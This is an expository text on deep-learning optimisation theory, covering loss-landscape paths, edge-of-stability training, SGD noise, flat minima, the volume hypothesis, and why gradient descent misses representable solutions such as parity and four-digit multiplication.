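The two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x shows why extra neurons might make this possible. Every path between its two perfect fits, w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = −1, passes through a point where one weight is zero, and there the loss is 1. Now add a second hidden neuron, so that f(x) = (w₂w₁ + v₂v₁)·x, and start with both v weights at zero. The following path never raises the loss:

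1. Raise v₁ to 1. The output stays the same because v₂ is zero.
2. Raise v₂ to 1 while lowering w₂ to 0 at the same rate. The sum w₂w₁ + v₂v₁ remains 1.
3. Move w₁ from 1 to −1. The output stays the same because w₂ is now zero.
4. Lower w₂ to −1 while lowering v₂ back to 0. The sum again remains 1.
5. Return v₁ to 0.

Real networks have many spare neurons, but nobody has a full explanation of their low-loss paths. The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) argues that the common theoretical explanations fail. Yunis split partly trained networks into copies that finished training separately. If the split came late enough, averaging the copies' weights gave a better model than the copies themselves. In one experiment, more than 300 copies spread out over as many dimensions as their number allowed, rather than varying along only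 a few directions.

Such paths make it less surprising that different runs give equally good models. They do little to explain how SGD gets from random starting weights to a good model, since researchers look for these paths only after training has produced the models at both ends.

### A limit on steepness

The learning rate restricts which minima SGD can settle in. Near a minimum, a loss with one parameter looks like L = ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step with learning rate η gives

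x ← x − η·λx = (1 − ηλ)·x

Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1:

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | x shrinks towards the minimum |
| 15 | −0.5 | x changes sides at every step but shrinks |
| 20 | −1 | x jumps back and forth between two points |
| 25 | −1.5 | x changes sides and grows |

The search can settle only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be less than 2/η, or 20 in this case. At λ = 25, a search that starts 0.01 from the minimum is more than 1 away after twelve steps.

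This explains why the search in the earlier one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.04, could settle at the local minimum but not at the global one. At that learning rate the limit on curvature is 50, and the curvature is 36 at the local minimum and 72 at the global minimum. The filter selects for low curvature, and whether low curvature is associated with good models is a separate question.

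With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, has to stay below 2/η. For the line y = a·x + b and its two training examples, the sharpness is 6.85 for all values of a and b, so full-batch descent diverges at any learning rate above about 0.29.

### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that a network's sharpness adapts to the learning rate, whereas one would normally apply this limit by choosing a learning rate small enough for the network. They used full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise. While the sharpness was below the limit of 2/η, it kept rising. In one run with η = 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction. The swings grew,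 and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed close to 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises.

A smaller learning rate can keep sharpness below the limit of 2/η, but training then takes more steps. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a rate small enough to stay below the limit and 1,000 at a larger rate. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, with practically infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the limit above that peak would require a learning rate below 0.0009. The limit also restrains sharpness for as long as the learning rate stays the same. When they lowered the rate partway through a run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

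Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the swings do not grow forever. Their mechanism is visible in a made-up loss with two parameters:

L(x, y) = ½·y·x² − y

The curvature in the x direction is y, so y plays the part of the sharpness. The second term makes descent raise y, as training tends to do in real networks. With η = 0.1, the updates are

x ← (1 − 0.1y)·x
y ← y + 0.1·(1 − ½x²)

While x is small, y rises by nearly 0.1 per step. Once y exceeds 20, x changes sign at each step and grows in size. When its size passes √2, the second update begins to lower y. From x = 0.5 and y = 21, y climbs to about 21.6 in nine steps, then falls below 20 by the seventeenth. The swings then shrink until y has risen past 20 again. The instability corrects itself because large swings push the search towards a less steep part of the valley. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) points out that infinitely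 small steps produce no swings, so nothing stops the sharpness from rising.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, found that the path is much simpler once the swings are averaged out. They derived an equation for this averaged path, which they call the central flow. The loss along the central flow falls steadily. The measured loss is this falling loss plus a contribution from the swings, so it can rise while training is still making progress. The equation accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves for several practical types of network. But the derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, and solving the equation is feasible only for small networks. The analysis also takes the tendency towards greater sharpness as given, because nobody has explained it.

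These results explain how descent can work at learning rates that the standard theorems rule out, which is partly why it reaches a low training loss quickly. They don't explain why the training loss along its path keeps falling to a good level. Cohen and colleagues (2021) explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

### What batch noise adds

With small batches, the sharpness stays below 2/η, and the smaller the batches, the lower it stays. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to Damian's mechanism. Noise keeps the swings going even where they would otherwise die out, so they push the sharpness down before it reaches the limit. The predicted gap between the sharpness and 2/η is

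η·β·σ²/(4α)

where α is the rate at which training raises the sharpness, β is the strength of the self-correction, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction. In the made-up loss, α and β are both 1. If σ² = 40, the gap is 0.1·40/4 = 1, and the sharpness settles at about 19. Batches a quarter of the size have four times the variance, which widens the gap to 4. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

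SGD is still less well understood than full-batch descent. Each batch has its own loss function and curvature, and the quantity that settles at 2/η seems to be the curvature of each batch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that the loss can keep oscillating in stochastic training for reasons unrelated to this limit, so oscillation alone doesn't show that training has reached it.

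Noise also makes steep valleys harder to stay in. Suppose each example's loss is ½h(x − c)², where c is −1 for half the examples and +1 for the other half. The average loss is lowest at x = 0, where the gradients of single examples are h and −h, so the variance of the noise is h². With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and one example per batch, SGD hovers around the minimum, and the loss averages 0.026 above its lowest value if h = 1 and 5 above it if h = 10. The second valley is ten times as steep, but noise raises the loss about 190 times as much, which makes it easier for SGD to cross into a neighbouring valley.

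Many researchers have assumed that the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the standard argument for this requires the model to give every training label a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights. In the fully connected layers they measured, the variance grew roughly as a power of the curvature. The exponent was about 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy, and they proved that it must lie between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds. It is 2 in the example above. SGD's noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, rather than equal in all directions.

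Training does not seem to need batch noise to find models that generalise. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) trained small networks with and without random batches on 18 combinations of architecture, dataset and amount of data. Full-batch descent gave higher average accuracy on new images in 16 of them. The paper also cites work by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who matched the performance of SGD using full-batch descent with explicit regularisation.

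### Are flat minima better?

Researchers have long linked low curvature to better generalisation, and there are some plausible reasons for the link. Suppose the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss, but its minimum is 0.1 away. A model at the training minimum then has a loss on new data that is ½·λ·0.1² above the minimum, where λ is the curvature. That is 0.005 for a curvature of 1, but 0.5 for a curvature of 100. Rounding the parameters also raises the loss less at a flat minimum, so fewer digits are enough to describe the model, and models with short descriptions tend to generalise better. Nitish Keskar and colleagues provided well-known evidence for the link in 2017, when they found that small batches led to flatter minima and better test results than large ones.

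Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection in the same year. Multiplying all the weights in one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged (biases need matching changes), but it can change the sharpness enormously. In the two-weight network, the loss (1 − w₁w₂)² has a sharpness of 2(w₁² + w₂²) at its minima, which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD can settle at the first but not at the second, although both give the same output for every input.

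The objection shows that raw sharpness can't by itself determine generalisation. Among the minima that training actually reaches, though, flatter ones may still generalise better, perhaps when flatness is measured in a way that corrects for the scale of the weights. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested this by training networks on different amounts of data. From each trained model they moved in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold. These distances give an estimate of the volume of the low-loss region, or basin, around the model.

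One experiment compared networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images with networks trained on only 60, measuring the loss of both on the 60 images. Both kinds of network fit those images. The networks trained on 60 images sat in much larger, flatter basins of this loss, but classified only about 67.5 per cent of the test images correctly. The networks trained on all 60,000 sat in sharp minima and classified 97.7 per cent correctly. So some minima of the loss on the 60 images are excellent models, but training on those images alone does not find them.

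Flatness was still a useful guide to accuracy among networks trained on the same data. Smaller batches gave larger basins and higher accuracy, and so did sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat minima. On a modular arithmetic task, however, continuing from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data shrank the basin considerably but greatly raised test accuracy, while the training loss hardly changed. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network was simple without being flat, because it had learned the cyclic structure of the task.

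### How much of the space good models fill

Small differences in the flatness of basins make vast differences to their volume. If one basin extends 1 per cent further than another in each of 100,000 directions, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³². Almost any search might therefore end in a large basin, whatever its step size or noise. According to the volume hypothesis, among all the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more of the model space than those that do not. If so, a random setting that fits the data will usually be a good model, and SGD needs no special bias to find one.

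Why would good models take up more room? A single threshold neuron shows one possible reason. It has two inputs, each −1 or 1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. There are 16 ways to assign an output to the four possible inputs. If the two weights and the bias are independent standard normal numbers, the functions have very different probabilities:

| Kind of function | Number of functions | Probability of each |
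|---|---|---|
| Same output for every input | 2 | 10.8% |
| Depends on one input only | 4 | 10.8% |
| One input pair differs from the other three, as in "and" | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the inputs are equal | 2 | 0% |

Simple functions are more likely than complicated ones before any training. Suppose the correct output is x₁ and the training data cover three of the four input pairs. Two functions fit the data, the correct one and one from the third row. A random neuron that fits the data is therefore correct on the remaining pair with probability 10.8/(10.8 + 4.4), or 71 per cent. This advantage comes entirely from the volumes. The same volumes hurt generalisation when the correct function is less simple. If the correct function is "and", and the pair missing from the data is (1, 1), a random neuron that fits the other three is wrong on the missing pair 71 per cent of the time, because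 it usually gives the same output for all four pairs.

Deep networks also have a preference of this kind, known as simplicity bias. Pakman and colleagues cite *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), in which Chris Mingard and colleagues found experimentally that the probability of a function under random weights can fall roughly exponentially with measures of its complexity. When they changed the networks to weaken this bias, generalisation became worse. On this view, the volume of good models is large because networks favour simple functions and the patterns in real data are fairly simple.

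Suppose a random setting of the network's parameters gives the correct function one time in a million. Someone who guesses until a setting fits the data will try at most about a million functions. A function that is wrong on more than 10 per cent of inputs has a chance of less than 0.9²⁰⁰, or 7 in 10 billion, of fitting 200 random examples. The chance that any of a million such functions fits them all is therefore below 0.1 per cent. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of guesses, and doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has.

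### Guessing until the data fit

The direct test of the volume hypothesis is to draw random weights, without any pretraining, until a network fits its training data, then compare it with one trained by SGD. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues ran this test on very small datasets in 2022 and found that guessing did about as well as gradient descent. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein disputed this in 2024, attributing the result to how the earlier experiments set the initial weights and normalised the loss. In their own experiments, guessing did worse than SGD, and making the network wider helped SGD but not guessing. Both studies used at most 32 training examples and two classes, so they are weak evidence about ordinary training. Larger tests are impossible because the number of guesses needed grows too fast.

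In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) used proofs to study this question in a simpler setting, matrix factorisation. There, a model that multiplies several weight matrices together has to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements. The correct table has low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of every other row, so if the first row is 1 and 2 and the second row starts with 3, the missing number must be 6.

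Guessing provably gets worse as the matrices get wider, until fitting the measurements gives no advantage on the rest of the table. Each entry of the product is a sum over the width. As the sums gain more random terms, the entries behave more like independent random numbers, so matching the measured entries helps less and less in predicting the others. In a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, gradient descent from small initial weights provably recovers the table. This was the first proof of a case in which guessing generalises worse than gradient descent.

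Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so a guess that produces 1, 2 and 3 will produce something close to 6. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Their proof applies when the correct table has rank exactly one, the network has no nonlinearity, and the random weights are rescaled in a way that the proof about width does not use. The two theorems therefore don't settle what happens in a network that is both wide and deep. They do show that whether the volume hypothesis is true can depend on the architecture, and that guessing works in the deep case because the architecture happens to tend to produce the kind of table that is correct.

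### Counting the models that fit

Pakman and colleagues found a way to test larger datasets without guessing. They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so the number of possible models is finite, though even the smallest network has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible weight settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy.

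The algorithm takes a random walk through the model space, proposing to flip a few weights at a time. If it estimates that the proposed combination of training and test accuracy is a thousand times as common as the present one, it accepts the move with a probability of one in a thousand. It always accepts moves to rarer combinations. The estimates start out equal, and each time the algorithm visits a combination, it raises that combination's estimate, which makes further visits less likely. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller corrections. The final estimates show how common each test accuracy is among the weight settings that fit every training image. They peak sharply around one test accuracy, so a random setting that fits the data would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value.

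For the base network on MNIST, the accuracies on new images, in per cent, were as follows:

| Training images | Random setting that fits | SGD | Full-batch descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |

SGD's lead over random settings shrinks from 27.4 to 6.7 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient methods matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with Yang and colleagues' (2026). Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss models often generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD.

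The trend is less clear than these figures suggest. From 30 to 300 images, SGD's lead shrank for all six combinations of network and dataset, but from 300 to 600 it grew slightly for three of them. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink because both methods are approaching 100 per cent accuracy. If we count errors instead, the random settings for the base network on MNIST make 1.6 times as many as SGD with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. They make 1.7 times as many as full-batch descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so full-batch descent's advantage grows by this measure.

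The volumes clearly account for much of the generalisation in these experiments. With ten classes, a random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time, while the typical fit to 600 images is right 75 per cent of the time. Gradient training improves generalisation further in every case measured. The largest network had about 152,000 binary weights, and nobody has made such a count for a modern language model, which has continuous weights and an enormous dataset.

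## When a good model exists and training misses it

SGD usually finds a good model, but on some tasks it doesn't, even though the model space contains perfect ones. An architecture can represent a function if some setting of its parameters computes it. SGD can learn that function only if training reaches such a setting, or one nearly as good, in a practical number of steps.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives a general reason why training can miss a good model that the network can represent. Networks of moderate size can represent every function that a computer can calculate quickly. If SGD always found the best weights, it could learn all these functions from examples. Some of them are used in encryption, which would be insecure if anyone could learn them this way. So if that encryption is secure, SGD does not always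 find the best weights.

### Finding the hidden bits

The simplest example is parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, and its label depends only on the same k hidden positions. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has three ones there, so its label is 1.

A very small network can represent this function. Let s be the number of ones among three hidden bits. The expression

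max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Three hidden ReLU neurons are therefore enough, each with a weight of 1 on the hidden bits and 0 on all the others.

To learn the function, SGD has to find the right positions. There are 19,600 possible sets of positions when n = 50 and k = 3, and about 10¹⁴ when k = 25. Very few examples are enough to identify the right set. A wrong set gives the correct label for exactly half of all strings, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong set is left is about 1 in 9,000, even for k = 25.

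The same property makes the search hard. Suppose the hidden bits are 1, 2 and 3, and the current guess is 1, 2 and 4. The guess gives the correct label only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess with no correct bits does equally well, so accuracy doesn't improve until all three bits are correct.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the answer

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that gradients have the same problem. Write f for the network's output and h for the target function. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient, averaged over all inputs, is

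∇L = E[f·∇f] − E[h·∇f]

Only the second term, the correlation between h and ∇f, depends on the target. Different parities are uncorrelated, so ∇f can't correlate strongly with many of them at once. If G² bounds the average squared length of ∇f, the squared correlations over all possible targets add up to at most G². With M equally likely targets, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has an average squared length of at most G²/M.

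For k = 3 and n = 50, the part of the gradient that depends on which bits are hidden has a typical length of at most G/140. For k = 25, that length is at most about G/11,000,000. The theorem holds for any architecture, so adding neurons or layers doesn't remove the problem.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks to compute the parity of a random subset of n input bits, where each bit had an even chance of being included. The networks had 10n hidden neurons, more than enough to represent every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30, where there are about a billion possible targets, the networks did no better than guessing. They attribute this failure to uninformative gradients, not to local minima or saddle points.

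With few hidden bits, the gradient can still contain enough information. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, consider a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, with bits and labels coded as −1 or 1. The neuron can't represent parity, but the derivative for a hidden bit's weight differs from the derivative for any other weight. For n = 51, their formulas give these sizes:

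| Hidden bits | Derivative for a hidden bit | Derivative for another bit | Batch size at which noise equals the hidden-bit signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 94 million |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000003 | 290 billion |

A batch of a few thousand strings is enough to pick out two hidden bits in one step, but no practical batch is large enough to do the same for ten.

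### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of two to four hidden bits in random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with new strings in each batch. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. This held for every combination of string length, number of hidden bits and main network type, and for batch sizes from 1 to 1,024.

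In most of these runs, the error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Several results count against the explanation that training was a random search that finally got lucky, although such a search would produce a similar curve. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, yet none of a million training runs finished much earlier than the typical run. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which batches followed. Making the network wider eventually stopped reducing the time, whereas a random search would keep getting faster as more neurons searched in parallel.

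Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss was flat. This growth distinguished networks learning a parity from networks trained on random labels.

In a simplified model they analyse, steady growth can produce a plateau. Suppose the model multiplies three weighted sums, each over 100 bits that include one hidden bit, and all the weights start at 1. With a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the average gradient is zero for every weight except those of the three hidden bits. Each of those three weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three equal u, u grows at rate u², so at time t it equals 1/(1 − t). The other 99 bits in each sum add up to a random number, typically about 10 in size, which outweighs the hidden bit's contribution until u is large enough.

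| Time t | Weight u | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |

The model performs little better than guessing for four fifths of its training, although the important weights grow the whole time. Barak and colleagues prove that, for three or more hidden bits, the share of training spent on this plateau approaches 100 per cent as the strings get longer.

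A flat loss curve therefore doesn't prove that a search is stuck, but it doesn't guarantee later success either. Even in these experiments, the number of steps needed grew faster for longer strings than the results on short strings had suggested.

### Methods that see only averages

A statistical-query learner, an idea Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, receives averages over the data instead of individual examples. Each query requests the average of some quantity, such as how often bit 7 equals the label, and the answer is correct to within a set tolerance. To learn a parity of k out of n bits, such a learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries, even though on the order of k·log n examples are enough to identify the k bits.

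Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, avoids this limit by using the examples themselves. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for hidden bits and 0 for the rest. If the strings 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0, then, counting only whether sums are odd or even,

v₁ + v₂ = 1
v₂ + v₃ = 1
v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1, because 0 and 2 are both even. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, so bits 1 and 3 are hidden. For 50 bits, slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough, whatever the value of k. But a single wrong label can make the answer wrong. If even a small share of the labels is wrong, researchers believe that the number of steps every method needs grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and several encryption schemes depend on this being true.

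A gradient averaged over a very large batch is much like the answer to a statistical query. Whether SGD can do better than a statistical-query learner depends on the batch size b and on how precisely the computer calculates the gradient. Abbe and colleagues assume that the computer rounds each derivative to a multiple of ρ. They prove that if b·ρ is less than 1/8, SGD can imitate any learning method that uses examples, including Gaussian elimination. If b·ρ² is larger than a constant times log n, and the network and number of steps are of reasonable size, SGD can do no better than a statistical-query learner. With ρ = 1/256, the first result covers batches of up to 31 examples, and the second covers batches well above 65,536. Neither result covers the batch sizes in between.

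The first condition works because one example changes the average of b yes-or-no answers by 1/b. If rounding is finer than that, the learner can work out from the average exactly how many examples in the batch have a certain property. It can count the strings that begin with 1, then those that begin with 11, and so on until it has reconstructed a complete example.

In the proof, the network's starting weights encode the method that SGD is to imitate, and training uses the gradients to feed examples to that method. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) had already shown that SGD with small batches can learn parities efficiently from carefully chosen starting weights that don't depend on the hidden bits. This does not contradict the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs. *Provable limitations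 of deep learning* (2018) points out that their theorem is strong evidence that SGD will fail on parities, but not a proof. The constructions also don't show that an ordinary network with random starting weights would succeed.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

A similar failure occurs in ordinary arithmetic. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. The model had two layers and four attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text. It had to write the product's eight digits from right to left, without writing out intermediate steps. After training on 80,800 examples, it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole products. Accuracy on the training examples was equally low, so the model had not memorised them. Training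 for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference.

The same architecture got all 1,000 test products right after training with implicit chain-of-thought, a method in which the training examples at first include the working. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 and 360, then their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer were left. The finished model does the same task as the failed one, without written working, so standard training had missed an excellent model in the space it was searching.

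The digits in the middle of a product are the hardest. In 1234 × 5678, the rightmost digit needs only 4·8 = 32, which gives 2 and a carry of 3. The fourth digit from the right needs four products:

4·5 + 3·6 + 2·7 + 1·8 = 60

The fourth digit also depends on a carry of 6 from the third digit, and that carry depends on six more products. The running sum is 66, so the digit is 6 and the next carry is also 6. The leftmost digit depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers.

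The standard model quickly learned the first, second and eighth digits, counting from the right, and later the third. It never learned the fourth to seventh. A model with 12 layers and eight heads failed in the same way. Bai and colleagues conclude that scaling does not help, but they also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent. The failure of their own larger model shows only that adding some layers isn't enough.

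To find out what the successful model did differently, the researchers tried to predict the running sums from each model's intermediate results. The predictions were much more accurate for the successful model. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer. In the failed model, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to changes in the earlier digits of the input.

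Bai and colleagues then added an auxiliary loss to standard training, an extra term that scores something other than the final answer. They attached simple linear readouts to two attention heads and penalised errors in the readouts' predictions of the running sum. The two-layer model reached 99 per cent accuracy without training on written working. It learned the same three digits first, then most of the middle ones, and the sixth from the right last. The readouts play no part in writing the answer, so standard training could have found this model too, but didn't.

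Bai and colleagues describe the failed model as stuck in a local optimum because the loss on the middle digits stopped falling even though those digits still produced gradients. The parity experiments show that a plateau like this can also hide slow progress. Either way, standard training did not find the good model in the time allowed.

### The same multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers as a sequence and using a model that has to combine distant digits in a fixed number of layers, rather than from multiplication itself.

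Wei instead places two binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j contains the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next row. Every change depends only on neighbouring cells. For 5 × 7, the first column contains 35 in binary after six steps.

A neural cellular automaton can learn this procedure. It applies the same small network to every cell and its neighbours, rounds the results to whole numbers, and repeats. Wei trained a version with 321 parameters on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, with 50 to 200 pairs at each length.

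The automaton had much more help than Bai and colleagues' standard model. Its grid already contained every product of two bits, so only the adding and carrying were left. During training, a program that implemented the rule supplied the correct next state for random intermediate grids. The automaton only had to learn one step of a known procedure, rather than work out the whole procedure from final answers. It also worked in binary, where products and carries are simpler than in decimal.

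| Model | Input | Help during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard | Sequence of digits | None | About 1% |
| Transformer, implicit chain-of-thought | Sequence of digits | Working, gradually removed | 100% |
| Transformer, auxiliary loss | Sequence of digits | Running sums | 99% |
| Cellular automaton | Grid of bit products | Correct next state | 100%, even on much longer numbers |
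| Transformer on the grid | Grid of bit products | Correct next state | 0% on longer numbers |

The grid alone was not enough either. Wei's Transformers learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them.

For four-digit numbers, the search causes the failure, because Bai and colleagues found good models without changing the architecture or how the numbers were written. Wei's results show that a different representation can make a good model much easier to find, and they are the only results here that extend to far longer numbers. But the search can still fail on the grid. An 81-parameter version of the automaton learned the correct rule in only three of ten runs, so the other seven missed a model that the architecture could represent.

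### Searching over programs

Short computer programs can compute both parity and multiplication, which suggests searching over programs instead of weights. *LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025) starts from a classical result about trying every program in order of length. If a program of 100 ordinary characters computes the target function, the first program that fits 100,000 examples will almost certainly be wrong on at most 0.5 per cent of new cases. But the number of programs grows exponentially with length. Even with an alphabet of ten characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of length 20.

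LLM-ERM uses a language model to generate the programs. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, or choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the data. Singhal and colleagues gave 100 labelled examples to GPT-5 and asked it for a short Python function. They made up to five attempts, tested each function on another 100 examples and kept the best.

For comparison, they trained a Transformer with about 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 200 examples. These are the accuracies on new inputs of length 100, in per cent:

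| Task | Transformer | LLM-ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 49.7 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 50.3 | 100 |
| Recognising palindromes | 49.2 | 100 |
| Checking nested brackets | 51.4 | 80.1 |
| Recognising primes | 90.3 | 100 |
| Same, but non-primes also end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 58.8 | 100 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 49.8 | 50.1 |

The Transformer fitted all its training examples on every task, so its failure differs from the one in multiplication, where even training accuracy was about 1 per cent. On primes it relied mostly on the last digit, as the drop from 90.3 to 58.8 per cent shows. Both methods failed on SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to have no pattern that anyone could find.

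For three hidden bits, the Transformer's result is due more to the small training set than to a limit of SGD, since Barak and colleagues' networks learned such parities when given new strings throughout training. Parities with ten hidden bits are much harder to learn. A smaller Transformer with 76 million parameters still did no better than guessing on them after training on 100,000 examples, as expected from the theory.

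GPT-5 relied heavily on earlier gradient training, which had taught it many algorithms, just as random guessing around a pretrained model relies on the training that produced that model. In one run on ten hidden bits, GPT-5 tried some simple rules and then switched to linear algebra that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even, the approach behind Gaussian elimination. Prior knowledge helped much less when a model had to give the labels directly. Pretrained models remained near chance on most of these tasks, both after fine-tuning and when given all 200 examples in the prompt.

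### Changing the path to a good model

Implicit chain-of-thought and auxiliary losses change how training moves through the space of models without changing the space itself. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each picture contains one line that slopes up or down, and the label for a group of pictures is the parity of their slopes. One network gives each picture a score, and another combines the scores. With only the final label to learn from, training succeeded on groups of one or two pictures but made no progress on groups of three in 20,000 steps. With an extra loss that penalized errors on each slope, it found a good solution within 2,500 steps, even for the larger groups. Measurements at the start of training showed that noise almost completely hid the useful part of the final label's gradient for groups of three or more.

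Intermediate answers can help so much because they divide one huge search into many small ones. Suppose 25 of 50 bits are hidden, and the training data also include the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on. The first answer equals a single bit, so there are 50 possibilities. Each later answer combines the previous one with one more bit, which leaves at most 49. That makes at most 950 possibilities to check instead of 10¹⁴. But whoever provides these answers must already know which bits are hidden, just as Bai and colleagues had to know how to multiply to provide the running sums.

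A curriculum, which orders the training data from easy to hard, can require less knowledge. Wei cites *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), which raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent by combining several changes, including training on shorter numbers first. The result doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

For parity, a curriculum could begin with strings that contain very few ones. Suppose 25 of the 50 bits are hidden, and each bit has a 2 per cent chance of being 1. When a particular hidden bit is 1, the label is 1 in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent when that bit is 0. For a bit that isn't hidden, the label is 1 in about 32 per cent of cases whether the bit is 1 or 0. Each hidden bit therefore has its own effect on the label, and gradient descent can find it without first finding the other 24. Barak and colleagues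 cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a suitable distribution. Someone who controls the training data can choose such inputs without knowing which bits are hidden.

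## Why equal scores do not settle how a model works

The loss depends only on a model's outputs. If two models give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same training loss, even if they calculate those outputs in very different ways. The loss therefore does not determine which of the two training reaches. That depends on other factors, such as the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the data, or the implicit bias of the training method, which is its tendency to reach some low-loss models rather than others.

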